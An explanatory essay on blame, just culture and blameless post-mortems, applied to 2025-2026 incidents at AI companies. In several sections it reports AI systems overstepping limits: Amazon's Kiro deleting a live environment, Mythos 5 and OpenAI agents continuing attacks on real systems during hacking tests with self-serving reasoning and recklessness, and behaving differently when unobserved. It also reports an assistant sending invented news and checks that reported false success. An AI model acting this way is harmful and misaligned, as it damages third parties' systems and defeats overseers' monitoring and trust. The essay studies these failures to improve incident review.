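There are still reasons to suspect that AI companies have a higher rate of these incidents. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so their code review may have come under strain early. AI companies also do some dangerous things that most software firms don't, such as running hacking models unattended. A company that runs thousands of such tests before each release will leave a model connected to the internet more often than a firm that runs none, even if its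 staff are just as careful.

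## What blaming a person explains and what it leaves out

After the Claude Code leak, Boris Cherny wrote that "it's never an individual's fault - it's the process, the culture, or the infra[structure]", as ITPro reported. According to the management blog Lean Blog (2026), nobody lost their job. Cherny said that the person involved still had the company's full trust and that anyone could have made the mistake.

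Plenty of managers would agree that one slip is a poor reason to fire someone, but "never" goes a good deal further. The argument behind it has four steps:

1. People slip at a fairly steady rate, however hard they try.
2. Whether a slip does harm depends on the system around the person.
3. Punishment discourages people from reporting problems more than it prevents slips.
4. The remedy therefore belongs in the system.

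### How much people differ

Reason's 2000 paper offers some support for the first step. Reason observed that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. The two leaks of Claude Code's source code fit this pattern if different people were responsible, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether they were.

Time pressure, fatigue, understaffing and inexperience all raise the error rate. This supports the argument, because managers control most of those conditions.

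Explaining incidents only by process failures is harder to defend if some people are more prone to error than others. In 2013, Marie Bismark and colleagues found that 3% of Australia's doctors accounted for 49% of formal complaints about doctors. Complaints aren't the same as errors, and some specialties attract more of them, but it would be surprising if everyone in a profession were equally prone to error.

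A single slip is weak evidence about the person who made it. Suppose one engineer in ten slips twice as often as the others. For every nine slips the nine ordinary engineers make between them, the tenth makes two. A manager who fires whoever made the latest slip will fire an ordinary engineer nine times out of eleven, and the replacement may be no better. A long record of slips under comparable conditions would be much stronger evidence, but release errors are so rare that few engineers will ever have such a record.

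### What surrounds the slip

The missed step in the Claude Code release did harm only because no later check caught it. James Reason compared active errors to mosquitoes, which people can swat one by one, but more will come until someone drains the swamp where they breed.

Taken too far, this view treats people only as a source of faults. Reason also warned against that, describing research on nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres that had very few accidents despite dangerous work. People's ability to adapt to the unexpected was one of their most important safeguards. The maintainer who refused to approve Claude Mythos 5's malicious code during AISI's test was a safeguard of this kind. If that person deserves credit, then what individuals do presumably also matters when things go wrong.

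### Whether punishment silences people

The third step is the hardest to test, and it is more plausible for violations than for slips. Punishment may deter violations, which people choose, but it can't do much about slips, because nobody decides to forget something.

An engineer who realises ten minutes after a release that they missed a step may be the company's only chance to withdraw the package before an outsider opens it. If admitting the error could get them fired, they might say nothing and hope nobody notices. *To Err is Human* (National Academies Press) describes accidents as "a form of information about a system", and a company that frightens its staff will get less of that information.

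Reason argued that people report errors only where they trust the organisation, and that the lack of a reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. But his paper doesn't compare how many errors people report with and without the threat of punishment. A Danish law passed in 2001 allows a rough comparison. It protected aviation staff from punishment when they reported their own mistakes, with exceptions for the worst conduct. Reports to the air traffic control service rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the rise can't be attributed to the protection alone, and more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Still, such a large rise suggests that controllers hadn't been reporting freely before.

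Lean Blog gives a more commercial reason for keeping the employee. It retells a story about Thomas Watson, the founder of IBM, who supposedly refused to fire someone over a $600,000 mistake because he had just spent $600,000 training him. The point is fair, but a company is still badly protected against the next leak if it relies on one engineer remembering the last one, because that engineer will sometimes be away.

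### Knowing how it ended

People who judge an error almost always know what it led to. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of this knowledge in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some groups also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred. Fischhoff gave these groups different outcomes, so most of the outcomes they read were false. Students who read no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who read no outcome.

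The same thing happened in all 24 comparisons, with an average rise of 10.8 percentage points. Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. Those who didn't know the outcome gave the passage's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" a relevance rating of 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the British had won rated it 5.8. The same effect makes it hard to judge fairly how OpenAI's staff handled the June alert.

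Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students knew the supposed result but had to answer as if they didn't, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students had to guess what uninformed students elsewhere had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than students who didn't know it.

The participants were students reading short summaries with nothing at stake, and later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, a 2021 study of 890 people, repeated the second experiment and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73% of those who don't. One of the failures,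 *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), is harder to dismiss because it was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan in advance. Both failures looked at depressive symptoms and have very similar titles, so they may not be independent. The effect probably exists, but its size in a real investigation could differ from Fischhoff's 10.8 points.

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in the severity of the injury. According to a summary of the study, reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe. If software engineers judge the same way, they will consider someone who ships a stray debugging file more careless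 when millions of people hear about it than when nobody opens the package, even though the mistake is the same.

Fischhoff called it "unfair and self-defeating" to harshly criticize people for mistakes they make in a system without admitting that the system is fallible and improving it. He did not object to criticism that also addresses the system.

### Where "never" goes too far

Reason accepted that individuals are sometimes at fault. He wrote that some unsafe acts are egregious but the vast majority are not, and cited a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. Even at Chernobyl, his standard example of a disaster with deeper causes, he wrote that the operators wrongly violated procedures and switched off one safety system after another.

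In 2009 the doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals needed to balance "no blame" with accountability. Once a hospital has trained its staff and made hand cleaning easy, they wrote, a doctor who habitually skips it can no longer be excused as the victim of a bad system. They suggested suspending such a doctor from seeing patients for a week. In a software company, the equivalent might be an engineer who keeps disabling a release check that works well and takes ten seconds.

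Another objection is that managers choose the process, including the number of manual steps, the number of reviewers and the pace of releases. NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*, a syndicated report, quotes Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, who blamed "process errors" and called them part of an "incredibly rapid release cycle". The engineer who missed the step presumably didn't set that pace, so anyone who thinks it was reckless should criticize the people who did.

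Managers work under pressure too, from competitors and investors, and hindsight distorts judgments of them just as much. If every decision has an earlier cause, an inquiry could go back indefinitely without finding anyone responsible. It can reasonably stop at people who knew about a weakness and had the power and time to fix it. By that standard, the case against Anthropic's managers is stronger for the 2026 leak than for the 2025 one, because they had learned of the weakness from the first leak. The case is also stronger against the OpenAI executives who put the release date ahead of a warning about monitoring than against the staff on call.

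Blaming a process can also excuse everyone involved. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a bad result, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Managers can also escape responsibility by blaming a junior colleague, and Reason noted that they benefit if they can separate an employee's error from the institution.

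Cherny's statement is better than that, partly because the head of a product comes close to blaming himself when he says the process was at fault. He also said the team had made "a few improvements" to its automation, but he didn't publicly say what they were or who has to make sure they work. A process explanation that includes those details gives people something to check. Anthropic may well have written them down internally, where they would be most useful.

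### Just culture and the substitution test

Just culture is meant to keep the benefits of the system view while still holding people responsible. Reason describes it as a shared understanding of where to draw the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. The best-known version comes from David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer who was also Reason's source for the 90% figure. Marx distinguishes three kinds of conduct.

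| Marx's category | What it means | Example in a release | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | The person didn't intend the act or its result | Running the command from the wrong folder | Console the person and repair the system |
| At-risk behaviour | The person chose a shortcut without seeing the risk, or wrongly thought it justified | Skipping an inspection that has never found anything | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
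| Reckless behaviour | The person knew of a serious, unjustifiable risk and took it anyway | Disabling a check after a warning that the package contains secret code | Discipline |

The table doesn't include the size of the damage. An engineer who runs the command from the wrong folder has made a human error whether it exposes a logo or the company's entire source code. Caplan's study of anaesthetists is a reminder of how hard it is to judge an error without being influenced by the damage.

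At-risk behaviour is the most difficult category, because the investigator has to decide what somebody believed. The substitution test helps with this. Neil Johnston, who worked on aviation safety, proposed it in 1995, and Reason adopted it two years later. The investigator imagines a colleague with similar training and experience in the person's place, with the same information and time pressure. If the colleague would probably have done the same, blaming the original person achieves little, because the next person in the job will do it too. If the colleague would probably have acted differently, the investigator has to find out why this person acted as they did. The cause might be recklessness, illness or a gap in training.

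The test requires an investigator who knows the outcome to estimate what somebody else would have thought without knowing it. In Fischhoff's third experiment, people who knew the outcome did this badly. A better method is to describe the situation to several colleagues who haven't heard how it ended and ask what they would do. Better still, the investigator can look at what colleagues actually did. If release records show that six of eight engineers routinely skipped the same inspection, the investigator doesn't have to rely on anyone's guess about what colleagues would do.

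Those records would clear the engineer but would not justify the practice. If a whole team has gradually picked up a bad habit, everyone on it passes the test, and the investigator should look at whoever was supposed to notice it.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker raises a more basic objection in his book *Just Culture* (2007). He argues that people decide whether an act is culpable rather than discover it as a property of the act, so it matters a great deal who decides and what they stand to gain. xAI twice attributed a problem with its chatbot to an employee, and both cases illustrate his point.

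### xAI and the unnamed employees

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The line was an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had pushed a change that they "thought would help" without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes another post in which he wished the employee had talked to him first.

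According to Babuschkin, the employee meant well, so this was probably a mistake or at-risk behaviour. The result of the substitution test depends on whether xAI's engineers normally asked before changing the prompt, which he didn't explain. If they didn't, a colleague might easily have done the same. The Decoder (2025) reported that the change had slipped through a review before a larger update went live. If so, at least one other person had a chance to stop it, and the employee's failure to ask explains only part of what happened.

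The remark about culture also suggests that the employee wasn't solely responsible, since the company has to teach new staff how it works and decide whether they can change the product for every user. Babuschkin was dividing responsibility between the employee and the company, and as xAI's head of engineering he held much of the company's share.

Three months later, on 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's statement that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

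If that is accurate, the second employee looks more culpable than the first. Most engineers who know that a review is mandatory don't bypass it to insert a political instruction, so this employee would probably fail the substitution test. But the published facts don't show whether the employee knew the rule, or whether colleagues also bypassed the review when it got in the way. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

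Even if this person acted recklessly, blaming them doesn't explain why one employee could still change the live prompt without review, three months after an unapproved change had embarrassed the company. xAI didn't promise further checks to prevent this until after the second incident. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could comment on changes, according to IT-Online. That was a sensible safeguard, but it relies on the public to notice a bad change, probably after it has taken effect.

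Grok failed again in July, when its replies praised Hitler and xAI temporarily took it offline. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, linked the series of failures to Grok's training material and instructions, which are the company's responsibility rather than that of one badly behaved employee.

### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon defended its AI coding tool, Kiro, by blaming a user for an outage. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that one of Amazon's cloud services had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Kiro make changes. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tool had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said that the outage affected a single service in part of China, that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer involved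 had "broader permissions than expected".

The "user error" label is weaker if the permissions were broader than anyone expected, because a colleague with the same role and the same tool would probably have had the same accident. The engineer therefore seems to pass the substitution test. The latent condition was the badly configured role, which somebody else may have set up. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review for everyone's access to production systems, which also fits a system explanation better than a personal one.

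Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual work. That is true of the permissions, but less convincing for the decision to delete the environment, if the newspaper's sources described it correctly. The substitution test applies to the tool as well. A competent engineer with the same excessive permissions who needed to change a live service would be unlikely to start by deleting it. Amazon dismissed this question by saying "not AI error", but the access settings and the tool's choice could both have been at fault, and fixing the settings doesn't make the tool choose better.

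### When a process explanation comes too early

Anthropic made a similar error about its own models, and corrected it. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed the first three break-ins during its hacking tests and judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, and the models had written in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were simulated. Anthropic concluded that the models believed what they had written. In its post announcing the break-ins, it also invoked a "blameless postmortem culture".

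Six weeks later, in September, Anthropic took much of this back. It still named a configuration error as the immediate cause, but it had also found two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

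Part of the new evidence came from something close to a literal substitution test. Anthropic replayed its models' runs with different evidence, which can't be done with a human engineer. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident, without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. Since the original had those signs too, the false statement in the prompt doesn't fully account for what it did.

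The replays also weakened the most encouraging finding in the July post. An internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When researchers reran that model from earlier points, it usually kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck. In a simulated hacking test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly identified the environment as fake.

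Anthropic's July explanation had some basis, since isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents. Its mistake was inferring that because this one fix would have been enough, there was little else to fix. Anthropic had started its review only a week before publishing, and it attributed the limits of its first analysis to wanting to disclose quickly. A company in that position can immediately report what happened and leave the cause open.

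There are good reasons for blameless reviews to be generous to people, who may hide problems if they fear punishment. Those reasons don't transfer easily to software, and being generous to a model can leave a dangerous fault in the next version. In one parallel with people, however, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

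The model's behaviour can also be traced to human decisions. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. Anthropic left these out of the second version's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake and that this probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

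A comparable team might well have made the same choice on the evidence available at the time. Anyone who finds the choice obviously wrong today knows about the break-ins, and about follow-up experiments that Anthropic ran only after the model was finished.

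## How a blameless post-mortem works and what the evidence shows

In a blameless post-mortem, a team writes down what happened in an incident, what caused it and what will change. The team tries to understand why people's actions made sense at the time, and managers agree not to punish honest mistakes. Software companies borrowed the practice from aviation and medicine.

### Where the practice came from

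In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which had no system for warning other airlines.

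The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such warnings centrally. Pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the scheme. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* calls NASA an "honest broker" with no power to enforce rules. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

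NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA is not allowed to try to find out who sent them. If the FAA learns of a violation by other means, it waives the penalty for someone who has reported it, if they meet the conditions NASA lists. The violation must have been inadvertent, the person must have reported it within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found them guilty of another in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. This is a just culture rather than an amnesty, since a pilot who deliberately breaks a rule can still lose their licence. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) still has NASA receive the reports as a third party.

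John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, popularized the software version with a May 2012 essay, which he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Like Reason, he argued that people hold back information when they fear punishment. Google described its own version in a 2016 book on site reliability engineering, its name for the work of keeping large services running. The book's chapter *Postmortem Culture* tells Google's engineers to assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had.

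A company can't copy the aviation scheme exactly. NASA protects a pilot by hiding who they are, but on a small software team everybody knows who made the release. The engineer is protected only by the managers' promise not to punish them, and one dismissal could make people doubt that promise.

### From the decision to review to the follow-up

A company should decide in advance which events require a post-mortem, because afterwards the people involved may prefer to skip it. Google's usual criteria are noticeable downtime, any loss of data, an intervention by the engineer on call, a slow recovery, and a failure of monitoring. The Claude Code leak would have qualified, since Anthropic had to withdraw a release and an outsider noticed the problem first. OpenAI's alert of 27 June might not have, because nothing was down and the staff on call let the test continue. An AI company therefore needs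 some criteria of its own, such as requiring a review whenever a test reaches a network it shouldn't, even if no harm follows. Google also lets anyone with a stake in an event request a review. A similar rule at OpenAI would have given the team that saw the message board in May a way to raise it.

The next step is to write a timeline. *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016), a manual for people who run these meetings at Etsy, recommends that those closest to the event draft it from chat logs, graphs and records of commands. A facilitator who had no part in the incident studies the draft and invites everyone who appears in it to the meeting. The facilitator also talks beforehand to the people who would usually be blamed, partly to find out what they are afraid of.

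In the interviews and the meeting, the facilitator asks people to describe what they did and saw. "What was on your screen when you decided it was finished?" is a better question than "Why didn't you check the package?", because the second assumes the person was at fault. Allspaw says an engineer should be able to recount, without fear, their actions, the effects they observed, their expectations, their assumptions, and their understanding of events as they unfolded.

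Allspaw reasons that people wouldn't take an action unless it made sense to them. This reasoning holds for mistakes and most violations but not for slips, which nobody decides to make. With a slip, it is more useful to ask what else the person was doing and whether anything on the screen would have reminded them.

Practitioners disagree about what to do with the answers. Google's reviewers check whether the team has looked deeply enough for the root cause. Allspaw and colleagues tell facilitators not to look for causes at all, because a single neat story hides the differences between what various people saw. A useful middle way comes from Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of one AI assistant's failures. Each of Wu's reviews has to identify three things:

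- The trigger is the event that set off the failure.
- The amplifier is the design flaw that let it spread.
- The concealer is whatever was missing that would have let someone notice.

In one of Wu's cases, the trigger was an error page returned by a web service. The amplifier was a logging bug that saved the page as data. The assistant then wrote a confident news analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to its user. No test covered invented news, so every automated check passed. A review that stopped at the trigger would have found only that a web service had failed, not the logging bug or the gap in testing.

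Then the team agrees on actions. According to The Chief I/O's *Improving Postmortem Practices with Veteran Google SRE, Steve McGhee*, each Google post-mortem has at least one action to detect similar problems better, one to recover from them faster and one to prevent them. Every action has a priority and a single owner. It also needs a deadline, or the owner can postpone it indefinitely.

Etsy's guide, by contrast, says the goal of the meeting is to learn, not to produce a list of repairs. It warns of a "dashboard trap", in which each incident adds another graph for someone to check, until nobody can pick out the one that matters. A company can do both by holding one meeting to understand the incident and another, a few days later, to choose the actions.

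At Google, senior engineers review the draft post-mortem, and the team then shares it with as many colleagues as could learn from it. Some teams hold reading clubs for old post-mortems. New engineers also re-enact past incidents with the person who led the original response present. That would suit fast-growing AI companies, where new staff might otherwise not learn what earlier checks are for.

Follow-up is easy to neglect because the incident is over by then. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) includes follow-up actions in its definition of a post-mortem, so by that definition a review without any is unfinished. Someone also has to find out whether a completed action works. Wu does this by deliberately breaking the system to see whether the new check detects the fault. He had become suspicious of checks after finding 67 that had been running empty commands for months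 and reporting success.

### The template applied to the Claude Code leak

Anthropic hasn't published a post-mortem of the March 2026 leak. The table fills in as much of one as the public facts allow.

| Part of the review | What is public | What only Anthropic knows |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a review | A stranger found private source code in a public release | Whether the company held a formal post-mortem |
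| Impact | About 512,000 lines of code; no credentials, by Anthropic's account | What the leak cost in lost advantage and staff time |
| Timeline before the leak | A similar leak in February 2025 | What staff changed after that leak, and when the map began to enter the package |
| Timeline afterwards | Chaofan Shou's post on 31 March; the withdrawal of version 2.1.88; the takedown that disabled about 8,100 repositories | When the first employee noticed, and who approved each decision |
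| What people knew | Boris Cherny's statement that someone did one manual step incorrectly | Which step it was, what the person saw, and how colleagues usually did it |
| Trigger | The faulty step | Whether it was a slip or a mistake |
| Amplifier | An exclusion list that did not cover `.map` files, and a public registry from which copies spread at once | Whether a later check existed, and why it let the package through |
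| Concealer | The program worked normally with the map inside | Whether any alarm covered the size or contents of packages |
| Actions | "A few improvements" to automation | What they are, who owns them and when they are due |
| Follow-up | Nothing | Whether anyone has tested the new checks |

The public record is most complete for events that outsiders could observe and least complete for what people knew, which is what a blameless review is meant to find out.

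The most useful thing to find out is probably how the engineer's colleagues did the same step. If they all did it the same way, the release instructions need to change. If the others had a habit that protected them, such as checking the package size before publishing, the company has found an unwritten safeguard that it can automate. Etsy's guide recommends looking for such habits, on the grounds that staff prevent most accidents in ways their managers don't know about.

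An action list for this leak might include a reminder to all engineers, a second person's approval for each release, and a program that blocks the release of any package containing an unexpected file. The reminder takes the least effort, but the program is the most likely to work. The entry for the program might name the head of the release team as owner, set a deadline of two weeks, and require a test that tries to publish a dummy package containing a source map. These details are invented, but an entry like this would let an outsider check whether the company had done what it promised.

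### Evidence about reporting

The best-supported claim for blameless reviews is that people report more when they feel safe. In aviation, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a rise from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a presentation by the programme's director (Hooey, 2021), puts the figure at about 100,000 a year by 2021. Air traffic also grew and filing a report became easier, so the scheme's legal protection can't explain the whole increase. Still, people would be unlikely to send more than 1.8 million reports to a scheme they distrusted.

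Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found something similar in hospitals. Her 1996 study compared medication errors in eight hospital units. The units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork highest had the highest recorded error rates, the opposite of what she had expected. The rates differed roughly tenfold between units. A colleague who didn't know the rates then visited the units and found that staff talked about mistakes more openly where the recorded rates were high. Edmondson concluded that the good teams probably reported more errors rather than making more.

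Eight units is a very small sample, and the study couldn't count undetected errors. The explanation is plausible, but the numbers alone don't rule out that some of the friendly units really were less careful.

Edmondson later used the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as admitting an error or asking a naive question. Her 1999 study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work. In 2006, she and Ingrid Nembhard surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Staff felt safer and took more part in improving care where the doctors in charge invited others to contribute. Both studies surveyed people at one point in time, so success could also have made them feel safe. Neither study counted accidents.

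A rising number of reported incidents can therefore be good news for an AI company. Teams will write fewer post-mortems if managers reward them for having few. Google warns against stigmatising people or teams who write a lot of them, and gives an example of rewarding someone instead. An engineer released a change that took down a critical service, then reversed it within four minutes. Colleagues gave him two small bonuses, and an audience of thousands applauded him at a company meeting.

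### What organisations do with the lessons

An honest account of an incident can still lead to useless actions. The best evidence comes from medicine. Hospitals investigate serious harm with a root cause analysis, which is similar to a post-mortem and is also meant to focus on systems rather than individuals. Safety specialists sort the resulting actions by strength. Weak actions, such as training, warnings and new policies, rely on people to remember them. Checklists and software aids are stronger. The strongest actions change the equipment or process so that the error is difficult or impossible to make.

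In 2018, Peter Hibbert and colleagues published a review of 227 root cause analyses from the Australian state of Victoria, which contained 1,137 recommendations. They rated 8% of the recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. About 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendations. Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues had found similar results at an American teaching hospital in 2017. Training made up 20% of the 731 proposed solutions there, more than any other type, and the same types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

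The ratings are based on the type of action, not how well it worked, and training is sometimes the right choice. But reviewers can usually order training on their own authority, while redesigning a machine requires money and someone else's agreement. Software companies have an advantage because the engineers in a post-mortem can often rebuild the tool themselves.

Even organisations with strong reasons to learn from failure may do it haphazardly. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 10 engineers at a national space research centre, whose flight software department supports about 15 missions, and five people at four other organisations where failures can be dangerous or costly. Learning was mostly informal, and failures recurred. The engineers blamed lack of time, staff turnover, scattered documents and weak enforcement of the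 process. Two of the 10 co-authored the study, and interviews can't establish how often failures recurred. The findings concern how seldom organisations follow the full process, so they aren't evidence against the process itself. But they make it harder to believe that a company releasing software every day will follow it unless someone is responsible for enforcing it.

### Evidence about fewer incidents

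It is much less clear that blameless reviews make incidents rarer. Google wrote in 2016 that it could say "with confidence" that its post-mortem culture had led to fewer outages, but gave no figures. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's later workbook, makes a similar claim based on the company's experience. Google has more experience than almost anyone, and presumably has the data. But it also improved its software, hardware and staffing during the same years, and it has not published a comparison that would separate the effects.

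Aviation has the same difficulty. Flying in the United States has become far safer since 1976, but the reporting system came in at nearly the same time as a rule, adopted after the TWA crash, that airliners carry a device to warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Accident statistics therefore can't easily show how much each of them helped.

In medicine, Jimmy Martin-Delgado and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of root cause analysis in 2020, and only two could establish that it had improved patient safety. Research on debriefs, in which a team discusses a task it has just finished, is more encouraging. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. This is good evidence that discussing recent work helps people do it better, but it applies less to rare accidents,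 because most of the tasks gave quick feedback and an accident like a leaked source map may not happen again for years.

Wu gives the only detailed figures for an AI system. He documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that he runs with Claude's help. He defines a silent failure as one where no usable warning reaches a person. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of them, while the system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none.

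Wu then examined 15 of the incidents to see what his automated rule checks had achieved. They had prevented 0% of them, but the checks he added afterwards could block 87% from happening again. The first figure had to be 0%, because a failure that the checks had prevented would never have become an incident. The 87% is more informative, though Wu was assessing his own system.

He found that new silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate even as he added defences. The reviews seem to have stopped old failures from returning without making new ones less likely. When a lesson led only to a repair in one file, the same flaw recurred within days elsewhere in the system. A scanner that searched all the code for the flaw did better, which supports taking broader action after each review. But he studied one assistant with one operator over eight weeks, which is weak evidence about a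 company with thousands of staff.

Better evidence will be hard to get because serious incidents are rare. A company that averages four a year will have two or fewer in about 24% of years by chance. If it introduced post-mortems just before such a year, it would probably credit them with halving its incidents.

Companies still have good reason to hold these reviews. A review takes a few days of work, and learning more about their own failures is useful whether or not the number of failures measurably falls. But the evidence doesn't support treating a blameless culture as a safeguard in itself. It helps a company find out which safeguards it still needs to build.

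### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's reviews measure up

Google and Etsy wrote their templates for internal use, and both AI companies may have fuller unpublished documents. But other companies and the public can learn only from the published reviews.

| Part of the review | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline of staff actions | Dates for most of the main decisions | Detailed from the start of its search on 23 July, sparse before that |
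| What staff knew | Leaders did not know about the message board or see its significance | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection |
| Why their decisions made sense | Almost nothing | Little on the test set-up, more on model training |
| Contributing causes | Software flaws, model behaviour, missing monitors, weak escalation | Reliance on one layer of defence, model behaviour, limited monitoring |
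| Actions | A long list, mostly without owners or deadlines | A long list, much of it complete, without named owners |
| Follow-up | A separate review of its processes, unfinished in August | A correction of its first account; a further investigation by METR |

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that its on-call staff advised against stopping the test in June, since no outsider could have discovered it. But of the items on Allspaw's list, it reported the staff's actions and left out their expectations and assumptions. Perhaps the responders believed that the sandbox would hold, or perhaps they had no authority to stop the run. OpenAI's plan to clarify who can pause a test would help with a lack of authority but not with misplaced trust in the sandbox.

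In its blog post, OpenAI repeatedly quotes the AI agents' reasoning, including their doubts about whether they were allowed to attack Hugging Face. It doesn't quote any employee's reasoning, and it explains less about why people let the test continue than about why an agent joined the attack.

OpenAI's actions vary in strength. Blocking outside network connections by default is a strong action because it works even when nobody is paying attention. A system that automatically ends tests when staff don't answer an alert would also be strong, but OpenAI was still building it in August. Clearer rules about who must tell whom are weaker, and they address the main reason the June warning was wasted.

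In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular should have tested the connections, watched the runs live, and read the records more thoroughly. Allspaw would call this a first story, an account of what people should have done. The second story would explain why skipping those checks had seemed reasonable. Anthropic supplied part of it a month later, when it wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" and that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after its evaluations had finished. It had also put its spring security effort into other systems. These details make the missed checks easier to understand, but Anthropic still hasn't explained what it had agreed with Irregular about internet access.

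In July, Anthropic took sole responsibility for the fixes, citing a "blameless postmortem culture". That is a decent way to treat a contractor, but it isn't quite what the term means, because a company can accept all the responsibility in public and still have employees who are afraid to describe what they did.

Anthropic's clearest account of a human decision concerns the training of Claude Mythos 5. It explains which exercises staff left out, what evidence they had, and why the resulting model appealed to them. Anyone who trains models can learn from this without knowing which employees were involved. Anthropic also followed up well. In September, it publicly withdrew its overconfident July explanation of what the models had believed. Few companies correct a review after publishing it.

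### What critics want and why companies hold back

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it had given the agents. This omission matters because Anthropic's experiments suggest that a clear statement of scope can affect whether a model stops. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's own post-mortem, which was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face was describing what an intruder had done, which is less awkward than describing what one's own staff failed to do.

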